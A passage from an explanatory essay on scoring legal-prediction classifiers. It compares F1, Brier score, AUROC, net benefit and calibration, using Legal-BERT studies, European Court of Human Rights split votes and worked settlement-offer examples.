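| Legal-BERT, baseline | 0.686 | 0.634 | 0.215 |
| Legal-BERT, BayesJudge | 0.687 | 0.659 | 0.200 |
| Always the base rate | 0.658 | 0.397 | 0.225 |

The baseline Custom Legal-BERT labels about 95% of the cases as violations. Its accuracy is respectable because the court found a violation in two-thirds of the cases, but its Brier score of 0.301 is very poor. A model that gave every case a 93% chance of a violation would get the same score, so the baseline seems to have been very confident about nearly every case, including those in which the court found no violation.

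With BayesJudge, the model finds 61% of the violations but also labels 64% of the other cases as violations, so its labels are slightly worse than guessing. Its Brier score of 0.245 is about what a model would get by giving every case a 52% chance. Probabilities so close to 0.5 fall on either side of the threshold almost at random, which would explain the loss of accuracy. The Brier score improves because the model has become less confident, although it has not learned to tell the cases apart. F1 barely changes because the gain on cases without a violation offsets the loss on violations.

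The baseline is better for a lawyer who needs only a label, though saying "violation" every time is nearly as accurate. The BayesJudge version is better for a lawyer who relies on the probability, because its Brier score is 0.245 and the baseline's is 0.301. But always predicting the base rate would score 0.225, which is better than either.

With 15 examples, only Legal-BERT beats the base rate. The human rights table has 24 rows across the settings with 15, 5 and no examples, and only three, all for Legal-BERT, have a Brier score below the base rate's 0.225. This comparison is a little harsh, because balanced training examples don't show a model that 65.8% of the test cases are violations. More of the models beat a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25, but a model that has only learned to predict close to 50% would also pass that weaker test.

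Azam and colleagues call Custom Legal-BERT the second-strongest model on human rights cases, "particularly shining in few-shot scenarios". With 15 examples, it has the second-best F1 of the four BayesJudge models but the worst Brier score. Legal-RoBERTa has a better Brier score even though it predicts "violation" every time and has the lowest F1 of the four.

### Two kinds of F1

The paper's two tables seem to average F1 differently, though the paper does not say so. On the overruling data, F1 is the harmonic mean of the printed precision and recall, as it should be for the positive class alone, but on the human rights data it often is not. For example, Legal-RoBERTa with the full data has a precision of 0.847 and a recall of 0.804, whose harmonic mean is 0.825, but the table gives an F1 of 0.819, which matches the macro-F1 of the reconstructed mistakes. The rows for models that always answer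 "violation" also show a precision of 0.329, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.397, the same macro-averaged scores that Chalkidis and colleagues published in 2019 for a classifier that always picks the majority class.

The choice between positive-class F1 and macro-F1 affects how well a constant answer scores. If Azam and colleagues had used positive-class F1 for human rights cases too, always answering "violation" would have scored 0.794, above the roughly 0.757 of Legal-BERT with 15 examples, the best model in that setting. If they had used macro-F1 for the overruling statements, the model that always answers "yes" would have dropped from 0.670 to 0.335 and no longer ranked above BERT. So part of the apparent conflict between F1 and the Brier score is a conflict between two versions of F1. On the overruling data, macro-F1 agrees with the Brier score about the models that always answer "yes".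 But macro-F1 still ranks Legal-BERT above Legal-RoBERTa on the full human rights data and above BERT with 15 overruling examples (about 0.87 against 0.85), while the Brier score ranks Legal-BERT below both.

### Claims that the tables do not support

Azam and colleagues write that their method significantly improves both F1 and the Brier score in all experiments on both datasets, particularly with 5 or 15 examples. The two main tables contain 32 comparisons between a baseline and its BayesJudge version:

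| Score | Better | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| F1 | 20 | 4 | 8 |

The claim is nearly right for the Brier score and wrong for F1. Five of the eight falls in F1 occur with 5 or 15 examples, where the method is supposed to help most. Several gains are also very small, such as the Brier score improvements of 0.001 to 0.004 on the full human rights data.

The consistent Brier gains are still evidence that the method does something. A model that has seen no labeled cases cannot have learned which facts lead to a violation, yet BayesJudge improves BERT's Brier score in that setting from 0.302 to 0.248, almost the same score as always predicting 50% would give. The most likely explanation is that the method pulls probabilities towards 50%, which helps any overconfident model. This is useful when training data are scarce, though simple temperature scaling might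 provide much of the same benefit, and the study doesn't compare the two. Azam and colleagues acknowledge that BayesJudge tends to become overconfident as the amount of data grows, even when it is wrong.

Small differences in the tables may be noise. On the full overruling data, the BayesJudge version of Legal-BERT has an F1 of 0.979 and that of Custom Legal-BERT has 0.973, a difference of three statements out of 480. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, tested their models on ten different splits of the same dataset and reported an interval for each F1, along with paired significance tests. Their Custom Legal-BERT scored 0.974, plus or minus 0.005, without any Bayesian method. In Azam and colleagues' tests, the same model scored 0.968 in the baseline version and 0.973 with BayesJudge, a gain no larger than that margin. They say they report averages over repeated rounds, but their BayesJudge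 figures for the full overruling data correspond to whole numbers of statements in one test set, which averages seldom would. Some of the figures may therefore come from a single round.

The researchers also treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration alone, although resolution and the difficulty of the cases affect it too. Legal-BERT scores 0.022 on overruling statements and 0.139 on human rights cases, but the statements are much easier to classify, so the lower score doesn't mean it is better calibrated on them.

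In one of Hoessly's simulations, two models had the same median Brier score, 0.176, but differed in calibration. The true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. One model overstated each by 10 percentage points, and the other was off by 10 points in a random direction. The first model's average forecast was 9.5 points above the observed rate, while the second model's was accurate. A claimant would have reason to distrust every forecast from the first model, while the second would be less informative but nearly calibrated.

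The study charts correct and incorrect answers by predicted probability for Custom Legal-BERT with 15 examples, which is the closest it comes to checking calibration separately. Most answers are correct when the probability is far from 0.5, and many are wrong between 0.45 and 0.55. This supports the suggestion that lawyers should review the uncertain cases first. But any model with some resolution would show the same pattern, even one whose 90% forecasts came true only 75% of the time.

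The researchers had ChatGPT add legal vocabulary to the uncertain statements and then classified the new text. Accuracy on these statements rose by 20%, or by 27% when ChatGPT also lengthened them, and the Brier score improved. Lawyers should be wary of the method because it changes the judge's words, and whether a sentence overrules a decision depends on those words. *BAKER* (Azam, Razzak and colleagues, 2025), a closely related paper by the same team, applies Bayesian inference and kernels to legal and healthcare documents.

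### The same problem with newer language models

A study of newer models finds an even larger gap between two scores, using AUROC, a measure of ranking, instead of F1. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), Saka, who works at the legal-AI company JudicialMind, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 200 human rights cases, half of them violations. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without one, so guessing gives 0.5. Like the best F1 that any threshold can reach, AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts.

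Each model used the facts to produce a probability for the whole case and a score for each paragraph. Saka then tried to improve on that probability by combining the paragraph scores using formulas for weighing evidence, an approach popular among legal-AI practitioners.

| Forecast | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, directly | 0.830 | 0.197 |
| Opus 4.8, combined | 0.816 | 0.451 |
| GPT-5.5, directly | 0.851 | 0.207 |
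| GPT-5.5, combined | 0.783 | 0.453 |

For Opus, the formulas hardly change AUROC but more than double the Brier score, making it far worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. A reader who saw only AUROC would conclude that the formulas did no harm.

The cause is the base rate that Saka put into one of the formulas. The formula starts with odds of about 8.8 to 1, from the 89.8% share of violations in the training data. It then multiplies these odds by each paragraph's odds divided by 8.8. A paragraph that the model scores at 70% has odds of 2.3, so it cuts the running odds to about a quarter of their previous value, even though a 70% score favours a violation. In one case that the court decided for the applicant, Opus scored nine paragraphs between 56% and 97% and gave the whole case 70%. The formula turned the paragraph scores into a 12% chance of a violation.

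Saka writes that the formula pulls forecasts towards the majority class, but this example shows the reverse. On a balanced sample, a model that gave every case a probability of zero would have a Brier score of 0.5, so scores of about 0.45 suggest that many of the combined forecasts were close to zero. Such forecasts can still rank the cases in the same order, which would explain why Opus's AUROC changed little. A simple average of the paragraph scores avoided this problem, giving Brier scores of 0.205 for Opus and 0.212 for GPT-5.5.

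The direct forecasts also show a small reversal, in which GPT-5.5 has the higher AUROC but Opus has the better Brier score. With only 200 cases, the 95% intervals for AUROC are 0.77 to 0.88 for Opus and 0.80 to 0.90 for GPT-5.5, so the reversal could easily be chance.

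## Error costs and the choice of threshold

Models A and B have the same F1, but a claimant who relied on model B would lose money on average. Suppose each of the tribunal's claims is worth £100,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, ignoring legal costs. A claimant with a strong claim is offered £80,000 to settle. Model A predicts a 70% chance of success, so the claim is worth £70,000 on average and a claimant who trusts model A settles. Model B predicts a 99% chance, so the claim is worth £99,000 and a claimant who trusts model B refuses. Since 70% of strong claims succeed, refusing brings in £70,000 on average, £10,000 less than the offer.

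On weak claims the error goes the other way. If the offer is £5,000, a user of model A refuses it because a 10% chance is worth £10,000. Model B gives the claim a 1% chance, worth £1,000, so its user accepts and loses £5,000 on average.

F1 at a threshold of 0.5 reflects neither loss, and matching the threshold to the offer makes F1 more misleading. At a threshold of 0.80, model A labels no claim a success, so its F1 falls to 0. At 0.05, it labels every claim a success and has an F1 of 0.571. Model B has the higher F1 in both cases, at 0.778, although only its user loses money.

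Multiplying each payoff by its probability is a standard way for lawyers to value a case, as the introductory guide *Expected Value of a Lawsuit* explains. Lawyers' probability estimates can be as inflated as model B's. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked 481 US attorneys with a case set for trial to name a minimum goal and estimate their chances of reaching it. The attorneys were overconfident overall. UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds* reports that those who were 86% to 100% confident reached their goals only 70% of the time.

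### The threshold that a decision implies

A claimant who refuses an offer in effect labels the claim a success. If the claim then fails, the label was a false positive and the claimant has lost the offer. Accepting an offer on a claim that would have succeeded is a false negative, and the claimant loses the difference between the offer and the full value. If the offer is a share c of the claim's value, a false positive costs c and a false negative costs 1 − c, both as shares of that value. For the £80,000 offer, these costs are 0.80 and 0.20.

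If the claim's true chance of success is p, refusing has an expected cost of c(1 − p) and accepting has an expected cost of (1 − c)p. Refusing is therefore better when:

(1 − c)p > c(1 − p)

Multiplying out gives p − cp > c − cp, which simplifies to p > c. A user with a calibrated forecast should therefore set the threshold at c. Flores and colleagues prove this for a whole set of cases in their critique of binary evaluation, and they call c the cost ratio. The cost ratio depends only on the decision, while the threshold that maximizes F1 also depends on the quality of the model.

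The same rule applies to decisions that don't involve an offer. If bringing a £100,000 claim costs £20,000, win or lose, then a failed claim wastes £20,000 and not bringing one that would have succeeded forgoes £80,000, so c is 0.20. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Taken literally, this makes a false conviction ten times as bad as a false acquittal and puts the threshold at 10/11, or about 91%.

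The rule fails if the forecast is miscalibrated. Model B's 99% is above the 0.80 threshold, but the true chance is 70%, which is below it. A user who knew this could correct for it, but that would amount to recalibrating the model. Legal costs also move the threshold. If a hearing costs the claimant an extra £10,000, refusing £80,000 makes sense only when the chance of success is above 90%.

### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

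Regret is the cost of a classifier's errors at a given threshold, compared with perfect prediction. If FP(c) and FN(c) are the shares of all cases that are false positives and false negatives at threshold c, the regret is:

R(c) = c × FP(c) + (1 − c) × FN(c)

The table shows the average regret per claim if all 100 claimants receive the same offer and follow the same model.

| Offer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
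|---|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | £3,000 | £5,500 | £3,000 |
| £25,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 | £15,000 |
| £50,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 | £20,000 |
| £80,000 | £8,000 | £13,000 | £8,000 |

Models A and B lead to the same decisions for every offer between £10,000 and £70,000. Outside that range, model B's users do worse, and at £5,000 and £80,000 they would do better with model C, which ignores the text.

The Brier score combines the regret at every possible threshold into one number:

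BS = 2 ∫ [c × FP(c) + (1 − c) × FN(c)] dc, with c running from 0 to 1

A single forecast can be used to check that squared error is twice the error cost integrated over all thresholds c. Suppose a model gives a claim a 70% chance and the claim succeeds. At any threshold up to 0.70, the model correctly labels the claim a success, at no cost. At any higher threshold, the label is a false negative and costs 1 − c. Integrating 1 − c from 0.70 to 1 gives 0.30²/2 = 0.045, and doubling that gives 0.09, the squared error of the forecast. If the claim fails, the label is a false positive at every threshold up to 0.70 and costs c. The total is 0.70²/2 = 0.245, and doubling it gives 0.49, again the squared error.

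For any forecast p, the same steps give (1 − p)²/2 for a success and p²/2 for a failure. Averaging over all cases and doubling gives the Brier score. Flores and colleagues state the result without the factor 2, but these costs require it, and the proof in their appendix ends with it. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, avoid the mismatch by setting the costs to 2c and 2(1 − c). They credit Murphy with a similar earlier result.

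If every offer between £0 and £100,000 is equally likely, the formula gives an average regret of half the Brier score times £100,000. This comes to £7,500 per claim for model A, £9,805 for model B and £12,000 for model C. Model B's miscalibration accounts for the £2,305 gap between models A and B.

Log loss also adds up regret over thresholds, but Flores and colleagues show that it divides the regret at each threshold c by c(1 − c). This gives more weight to offers close to nothing or close to the full value, where an overconfident model does most harm. That is why model B beats model C on the Brier score but loses to it on log loss.

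The link between the Brier score and regret holds only for users who compare the stated probability with c. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an example in which a decision tree has a better Brier score than naive Bayes (0.24 against 0.33), but naive Bayes ranks the cases better, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.67. The decision tree has the lower average loss when users set the threshold at c, but naive Bayes has the lower loss (0.188 against 0.248) when they use only the order of the forecasts and let c determine the share of cases to label positive.

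### Accuracy as a single threshold

When c is 1/2, both kinds of error cost 0.5, so the regret is half the error rate. Accuracy at that threshold is therefore 1 − 2R(1/2). In the settlement example, comparing models by accuracy means comparing them only on an offer of £50,000. Models A and B both have a regret of 0.10 and an accuracy of 0.80 at that offer.

Flores and colleagues argue that weighting all errors equally is rarely justified. In criminal sentencing, for example, accuracy gives a wrongful imprisonment the same weight as a wrongful release.

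Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give accuracy another interpretation. If a user keeps the same threshold whatever the costs, the average regret over all values of c is half the error rate. A claimant who refused every offer when model A predicted "success" at a threshold of 0.5, and accepted every offer when it predicted "failure", would have an average regret of £10,000. Comparing model A's probability with the offer reduces this to £7,500, a saving of £2,500 per claim. Relying on model B's labels also gives an average regret of £10,000, but using its probabilities reduces this only to £9,805.

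Flores and colleagues match scores to decisions by asking whether the user knows the threshold when choosing a model, and whether the user can decide each case separately or has room for only a fixed number, K.

| | Separate decisions | Only K cases |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or K uncertain | Brier score, log loss | AUROC, area under the precision–recall curve |
| Threshold or K known | Net benefit, accuracy | Precision and recall among the top K |

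Net benefit, explained below, scores forecasts at a single threshold. Settlement belongs in the upper left cell, because accepting one offer doesn't affect the others and nobody knows in advance what the offers will be. An advice centre that can represent only 20 claimants belongs in the right-hand column. If it picked the claims with the highest forecasts from model A or model B, all 20 would be strong and about 14 would succeed. With model C it would have to pick at random, and about 8 would succeed. Model B's miscalibration does no harm here, because only the order of the forecasts matters. F1 does not appear in the table.

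To see which scores researchers use, the same team had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). These are the shares of papers with binary classifiers that reported each score:

| Score | ICML | FAccT | CHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 61.3% | 33.6% |
| AUROC | not given | not given | 78.8% |
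| Area under the precision–recall curve | 8.7% | 2.9% | 27.7% |

Fewer than 15% of the papers used proper scoring rules such as the Brier score. F1 and the other scores not in the table each appeared in fewer than 25% of papers, so legal prediction's reliance on F1 is not typical of machine learning as a whole. A second, stronger language model confirmed the main findings, but people checked only a handful of papers. They found the counts for accuracy and AUROC good, but counting precision and recall sometimes required a judgment call. Accuracy probably does dominate, but the smaller percentages are less certain.

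### Net benefit and decision curves

The Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold between 0 and 1, and many decisions involve only a few of them. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, argue that this makes it a bad guide to which model doctors should use. They use net benefit instead:

NB(t) = TP/n − (t / (1 − t)) × FP/n

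Here t is the threshold and n is the number of cases. The fraction t/(1 − t) converts false positives into the same unit as true positives. At a threshold of 5% it is 1/19, because someone who acts on a 5% risk treats a missed case as 19 times worse than a needless intervention. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare this conversion to an exchange rate. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding 7 true positives per 100 people with no false positives.

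A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. It includes a line for intervening in every case and a line for intervening in none, which always has a net benefit of 0. A model is worth using only where its curve is above both lines. For the tribunal's claims, intervening means refusing the offer:

| Offer as a share of the claim | Refuse every offer | Accept every offer | Model A | Model B |
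|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.368 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.342 |
| 25% | 0.200 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 50% | −0.200 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 80% | −2.000 | 0 | 0 | −0.250 |

With offers of 25% or 50%, following either model is better than treating all claims alike. With offers of 80%, following model A means accepting every offer, because it never gives a claim more than a 70% chance. Following model B is worse than accepting every offer.

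Vickers and colleagues stress that a decision curve should cover only reasonable thresholds. In their example, doctors decide which men with a raised blood marker should have a prostate biopsy. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one serious cancer has a threshold of 10%. Vickers and colleagues stop the curve at 20% because they consider it unreasonable to require a higher risk before a biopsy.

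### The case against averaging over every threshold

Assel and colleagues' main example is surgery for a cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes in 20% of patients. Removing the nodes is fairly harmless and missing the spread is dangerous, so a threshold of about 5% is sensible. One test finds 95% of the patients with spread but correctly clears only 50% of the others, while a second test finds 50% and correctly clears 95%.

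| Test | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 95%, clears 50% | 0.410 | 0.169 | 0.090 |
| Finds 50%, clears 95% | 0.140 | 0.098 | 0.090 |

The Brier score strongly favors the test that misses half of the dangerous cases. Part of the gap arises because the score treats each test result as a forecast of 0% or 100%. When Assel and colleagues used the observed frequencies instead, the more sensitive test scored 0.139 and the other 0.117, where lower is better. The more sensitive test is better at every threshold below 20%, but the Brier score also counts thresholds above 20%, which make up four-fifths of the range and which no surgeon would use.

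The Brier score can also rank a less useful model above a more useful one when the models output probabilities. A model that overestimated the risk of cancer spread had a worse Brier score than one that underestimated it (0.171 against 0.154), but a better net benefit at a 5% threshold (0.158 against 0.148). Assuming that every patient's cancer had spread gave a Brier score of 0.80, against 0.20 for assuming that no patient's had, although the first assumption is much safer here.

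A lawyer checking whether a precedent is still good law loses a minute by reading a harmless sentence, but could lose the case by missing one that overrules it. The sensible threshold for flagging a sentence may therefore be a 1% or 2% probability that it overrules the precedent, and a classifier's performance at a 60% threshold is irrelevant.

Assel and colleagues agree that the Brier score measures the overall quality of predictions, and they have used it in the early stages of developing models. But they object to using it to decide whether doctors should adopt a model, or which of two models is better for patients.

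Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, show that the disagreement is only about averaging. At any one threshold c, regret equals (1 − c) times the gap between the base rate and the net benefit, so the model with the higher net benefit has the lower regret. For example, at an 80% offer, model B's regret is 0.20 × (0.40 + 0.25) = 0.13, which is the £13,000 in the earlier table.

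Averaging over thresholds requires an assumption about how error costs change with the threshold. The Brier score implies that the costs of a false positive and a false negative add up to the same total at every threshold. Millard and colleagues find that this holds only in very specific medical circumstances. It also holds when settling claims of equal value. If each claim is worth £100,000, a claimant who wrongly rejects an offer loses the offer, one who wrongly accepts it loses the rest of the claim, and the two losses always add up to £100,000.

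The assumption fails when the claims differ in value. Suppose that a firm spends £20,000 on every case it takes. For a £40,000 claim, the threshold is 50% and a false positive and a false negative cost £20,000 each. For a £200,000 claim, the threshold is 10%, a false positive still costs £20,000 and a false negative costs £180,000. The two errors add up to £200,000 on the larger claim and £40,000 on the smaller one, so the larger claim should count five times as much, but the Brier score counts both equally. The firm would have to weight each claim by its value.

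### A Brier score for a plausible range

Flores and colleagues accept that the full range is often too wide, and respond by averaging regret only between two thresholds, a and b. Their bounded Brier score does not require an integral:

1. Move every forecast below a up to a and every forecast above b down to b, then calculate the Brier score.
2. Do the same with the outcomes in place of the forecasts, so that a failure counts as a forecast of a and a success as a forecast of b.
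3. Subtract the second result from the first and divide by b − a.

The result is twice the average regret over the range. When a is 0 and b is 1, it is the ordinary Brier score.

With a threshold range of 5% to 20%, the bounded score for Assel and colleagues' two tests is 0.12 for the more sensitive test and 0.18 for the other, so the order is now what a surgeon would want. Flores and colleagues also re-simulated the miscalibrated models, but their versions don't match the originals. The model they label well calibrated has a worse ordinary Brier score (0.17) than the one that underestimates risk (0.15), which should not happen if the two rank patients identically.

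The original figures support the bounded score better. Converting Assel and colleagues' net benefits into regret at thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20% gives 0.040, 0.076 and 0.126 for the model that overestimates risk, and 0.049, 0.091 and 0.127 for the one that underestimates it. Average regret over that range would almost certainly be lower for the overestimating model, which Assel and colleagues think should be preferred.

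The range of thresholds can change which model a developer selects. Flores and colleagues compared models of breast cancer risk for deciding who should take a preventive drug, where guidelines suggest thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. One model, trained with a 2% threshold in mind, had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the other three. When the score covered only thresholds in the guideline range, the same model was the best, with 0.000545 against 0.000662.

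Civil legal aid in England and Wales sorts cases by their prospects of success. Legal Action Group's *Appealing Legal Aid Agency funding and costs decisions* lists the categories as very good (80% or more), good (60–80%), moderate (50–60%), marginal (45–50%) and poor (below 45%), along with "borderline" and "unclear" for cases that are hard to assess. A firm that hasn't decided whether to take on claims with moderate prospects or only those with very good ones could have a threshold anywhere from 50% to 80%. The table compares this range with the full range, and with that of a claimant who expects offers of 20% to 60% of the claim's value.

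| Range of thresholds | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 0.150 | 0.196 | 0.240 |
| 50% to 80% | 0.213 | 0.230 | 0.280 |
| 20% to 60% | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.380 |

Scores are comparable only within a row. For the firm, model A is still better than model B, but by less, because the models lead to different decisions only when the threshold is above 70%. For the claimant, the two models are equally good, because forecasts of 70% and 99% both lead to refusing every offer in the range.

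This also shows a weakness of the bounded score. Flores and colleagues prove that it is proper but not strictly proper, so it does not reward a model for stating exact probabilities outside the range. If the claimant who expected at most 60% then receives an offer of 80%, model B's fault becomes expensive, but the bounded score does not reflect it. A researcher could also choose the range after seeing the results. Any range between 10% and 70% would make models A and B look equally good.

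*Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) uses weights instead of a sharp cut-off, so that thresholds near the most plausible one count most. Flores and colleagues reply that experts can usually say which thresholds are too low or too high, but would struggle to say how quickly the weights should fall between them.

### When one threshold is enough

A score for a single threshold is better when the user knows the threshold before choosing a model, for example because a rule sets it. *The Civil Legal Aid (Merits Criteria) Regulations 2013*, as first made, allowed funding for full representation if the prospects of success were at least moderate, meaning 50% or more. Borderline cases qualified only if they were of significant wider public interest or overwhelming importance to the individual.

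A classifier used only to sort claims into those above and below 50% should be judged at that threshold. Net benefit at 50% equals the base rate minus the error rate, so it ranks models in the same order as accuracy. The tie between models A and B is appropriate here, since a funder using either would fund the same claims. F1 could rank two models differently from accuracy because it leaves out true negatives.

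However, the rules that set thresholds can change. *Civil news* (2016), a UK government notice, announced new criteria for borderline cases and cases with prospects below 50%, but left the criteria for cases at 50% or more unchanged. The *Civil Legal Aid (Merits Criteria) (Amendment) Regulations 2016* added a "marginal" category, from 45% to just under 50%. A developer who had kept the predicted probabilities could reclassify the same claims and score them again, but one who had kept only the labels at the 50% threshold could not tell which claims were marginal.

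## Confidence of classifiers trained on human rights cases

A claimant can safely compare a predicted probability with a settlement offer only if the probability is right, and in human rights cases it is not obvious what the probability should match. The European Court of Human Rights decides by vote whether there was a violation, and the judges sometimes disagree. A classifier's probabilities could match either how often the court finds a violation or the share of judges who vote for one.

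Two studies by overlapping teams in Munich examined BERT-type models on human rights cases. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, compared the models' probabilities with both the court's rulings and the judges' votes. Santosh and colleagues (2024) tested whether predictions made with low confidence are more likely to be wrong, so that the model can leave those cases to a lawyer.

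### Unanimous and split votes

The European Court of Human Rights sends cases under settled law to a committee of three judges and others to a chamber of seven, which decides by majority. A Grand Chamber of 17 judges hears a few. Xu and colleagues used text-matching rules to extract the votes from the judgments and added them to a dataset of about 11,000 cases. The dataset pairs each case with the articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that the applicant said the state had violated, which gives 17,604 pairs. The judges split on about 7% of the pairs. In about 60% of the split chamber votes, only one judge dissented.

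The researchers trained Legal-BERT to predict, from the facts and the list of alleged articles, which articles the court found violated. They scored it with a strict version of macro-F1 that counts as negatives only the articles that the applicant alleged but the court did not find violated. The model scored 69.3 on the 1,463 unanimous pairs in the test set and 53.7 on the 112 split ones.

They also measured how much the facts helped by comparing the model with one trained without any text, which could learn only how common each outcome is. On unanimous pairs, the facts multiplied the probability given to the correct outcome by 1.7 on average. On split pairs, the facts lowered it by about 8%. Among the split pairs, however, those with evenly divided votes were not noticeably harder for the model than those with one dissenter.

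### The distance from the judges' votes

Xu and colleagues compared forecasts with judges' votes using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. With two outcomes, this is the gap between the predicted probability of a violation and the share of judges who voted for one. If six of seven judges (86%) vote for a violation, a forecast of 99% is 13 percentage points away.

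The table gives results in percent for the original model, the same model after temperature scaling, and a model trained on vote shares.

| Test pairs | Measure | Original | Temperature scaling | Trained on vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | F1 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 67.3 |
| Unanimous | ECE | 23.3 | 3.0 | 22.0 |
| Unanimous | Distance from votes | 25.1 | 37.2 | 24.7 |
| Split | F1 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 46.2 |
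| Split | ECE | 29.9 | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Split | Distance from votes | 41.0 | 28.3 | 40.7 |
| All | F1 | 68.03 | 68.03 | 65.2 |
| All | ECE | 23.75 | 2.99 | 22.3 |
| All | Distance from votes | 26.2 | 36.6 | 25.8 |

Temperature scaling cut ECE to an eighth of its original value and left F1 unchanged, because it does not change the predicted labels. But the average distance from the judges' votes rose from 26.2 to 36.6. Xu and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling and ECE have shortcomings when judges disagree.

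The table does not really support that explanation, because the whole increase comes from pairs on which the judges agreed, while the distance fell on split pairs. After a unanimous vote the share is 0 or 1, the same as the ruling, so the distance is the absolute error, which rewards extreme forecasts (see the section on the Brier score).

A simplified example shows how large this effect is. A model that is right on 75% of the unanimous pairs and 98% confident in every answer has an ECE of 23 points and an average distance of 26. If recalibration lowers its confidence to 75%, its ECE falls to 0 and its distance rises to 37.5. These figures are very close to the real ones. The model's Brier score would improve from 0.24 to 0.19, and a lawyer would be better off with the 75% confidence. The increase in distance is therefore weak evidence that temperature scaling did any harm.

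The drop on split pairs is also unimpressive. The fitted temperature was 5.5, which turns a 99% forecast into 70%. If 60% of the split votes are 6–1 and the rest divide evenly between 5–2 and 4–3, a model that always said 50% would be an average of 27 percentage points from the actual vote share, slightly better than the scaled model's 28.3. Xu and colleagues likewise do not credit temperature scaling with better agreement with the judges, because it moved the forecasts towards the middle and left fewer of them close to the actual vote share.

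### Training on vote shares

Classifiers normally learn from a target of 1 for a violation and 0 for no violation. Xu and colleagues replaced this target with v, the share of judges who voted for a violation, and trained the model to minimise:

−v ln(p) − (1 − v) ln(1 − p)

For a 6–1 vote, this loss is lowest when p is 0.86, whereas the ordinary target pushes p towards 1. The change had little effect, probably because only 960 of the 14,513 training pairs had split votes and the target stayed the same for the other 93%. The average distance from the votes fell from 26.2 to 25.8, and F1 fell from 68.0 to 65.2. The large drop in F1 on split pairs may be chance, since the test set has only 112 of them and F1 rose on the split pairs in the validation set.

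Training on vote shares has had modest results elsewhere too. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, models trained this way only weakly predicted which comments the annotators disagreed about. Their AUROC on this task was 0.01 to 0.08 higher than that of a simple word-based model.

The facts of a case may also leave out what divides the judges. Xu and colleagues looked for features associated with closer votes, measuring closeness by entropy (0 for a unanimous vote, 0.41 for 6–1 and 0.68 for 4–3). Votes were slightly closer in cases against countries with stronger democracies (0.51 versus 0.48). The gap was larger between applicants the court regards as vulnerable and other applicants (0.62 versus 0.50), but that result is shaky because the reported p-value is 0.006, while the reported t-value of −1.89 would normally correspond to about 0.06.

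### The case against calibrating to the majority

The measure of distance comes from *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022), which starts from an ideal model that predicts exactly what share of people would choose each label. If 60% of people choose a label, the model gives it 60%. Its top answer is always the majority's, so its accuracy is 100%. But its confidence is below 100% wherever people disagree, so it is badly miscalibrated according to ECE. To get a perfect ECE, it would have to predict something other than the true shares.

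The researchers demonstrated this on pairs of sentences that had divided an earlier round of annotators. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence follows from the first. The ideal model had an ECE of 0.25, while a trained classifier with 74% accuracy had an ECE of 0.14, or 0.03 after temperature scaling, so ECE ranked the ideal model last. The argument has gained acceptance, and *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) still calls calibration to majority labels ill-posed when people genuinely disagree.

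The argument is much weaker for the human rights data as a whole, because most votes are unanimous. With the mix of votes assumed earlier, an average of 23% of the judges are in the minority on a split pair. A model that predicted every vote exactly would have an ECE of 0.23 on the split pairs but only about 0.016 on all pairs. The classifier's original ECE of 0.2375 is far too large for disagreement among judges to explain.

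A majority of annotators only summarises opinions about a sentence, and there may be no correct answer, whereas a majority of judges decides the case. A forecast of whether the court will find a violation should therefore be judged against the ruling, even when the vote was 4–3.

### A 4–3 vote is not a 57% chance

The share of judges who vote for a violation is not the same as the applicant's chance of winning, so a classifier that matches the votes can misstate that chance. Baan and colleagues assume that each person draws a label independently from the same distribution. Suppose that this were true of seven judges, so that each had the same chance of voting for a violation. The applicant wins if at least four do.

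| Vote | Each judge's chance of voting for a violation | Chance that the majority finds a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 4–3 | 57% | 65% |
| 5–2 | 71% | 89% |
| 6–1 | 86% | 99% |

Even under the assumption most favourable to the comparison, the vote share understates how likely the majority is to win. A model that matched the votes perfectly would estimate 86% for an applicant whose chance of winning is 99%. That applicant could accept too low a settlement as a result.

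The assumption that judges vote independently is also unrealistic, because judges on a panel hear the same arguments and deliberate together. If four judges are firmly on one side of a legal question and three are firmly on the other, the same panel would rule 4–3 every time, and the outcome would be certain. Xu and colleagues also cite research showing that the judge from the country being sued dissents more often than the others when the court finds a violation. A 6–1 vote may therefore reflect the makeup of the panel more than the strength of the case.

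Seven votes are also a small sample. If each judge independently had a 70% chance of voting for a violation, all seven would still do so 8% of the time. By comparison, the sentence pairs had 100 labels each.

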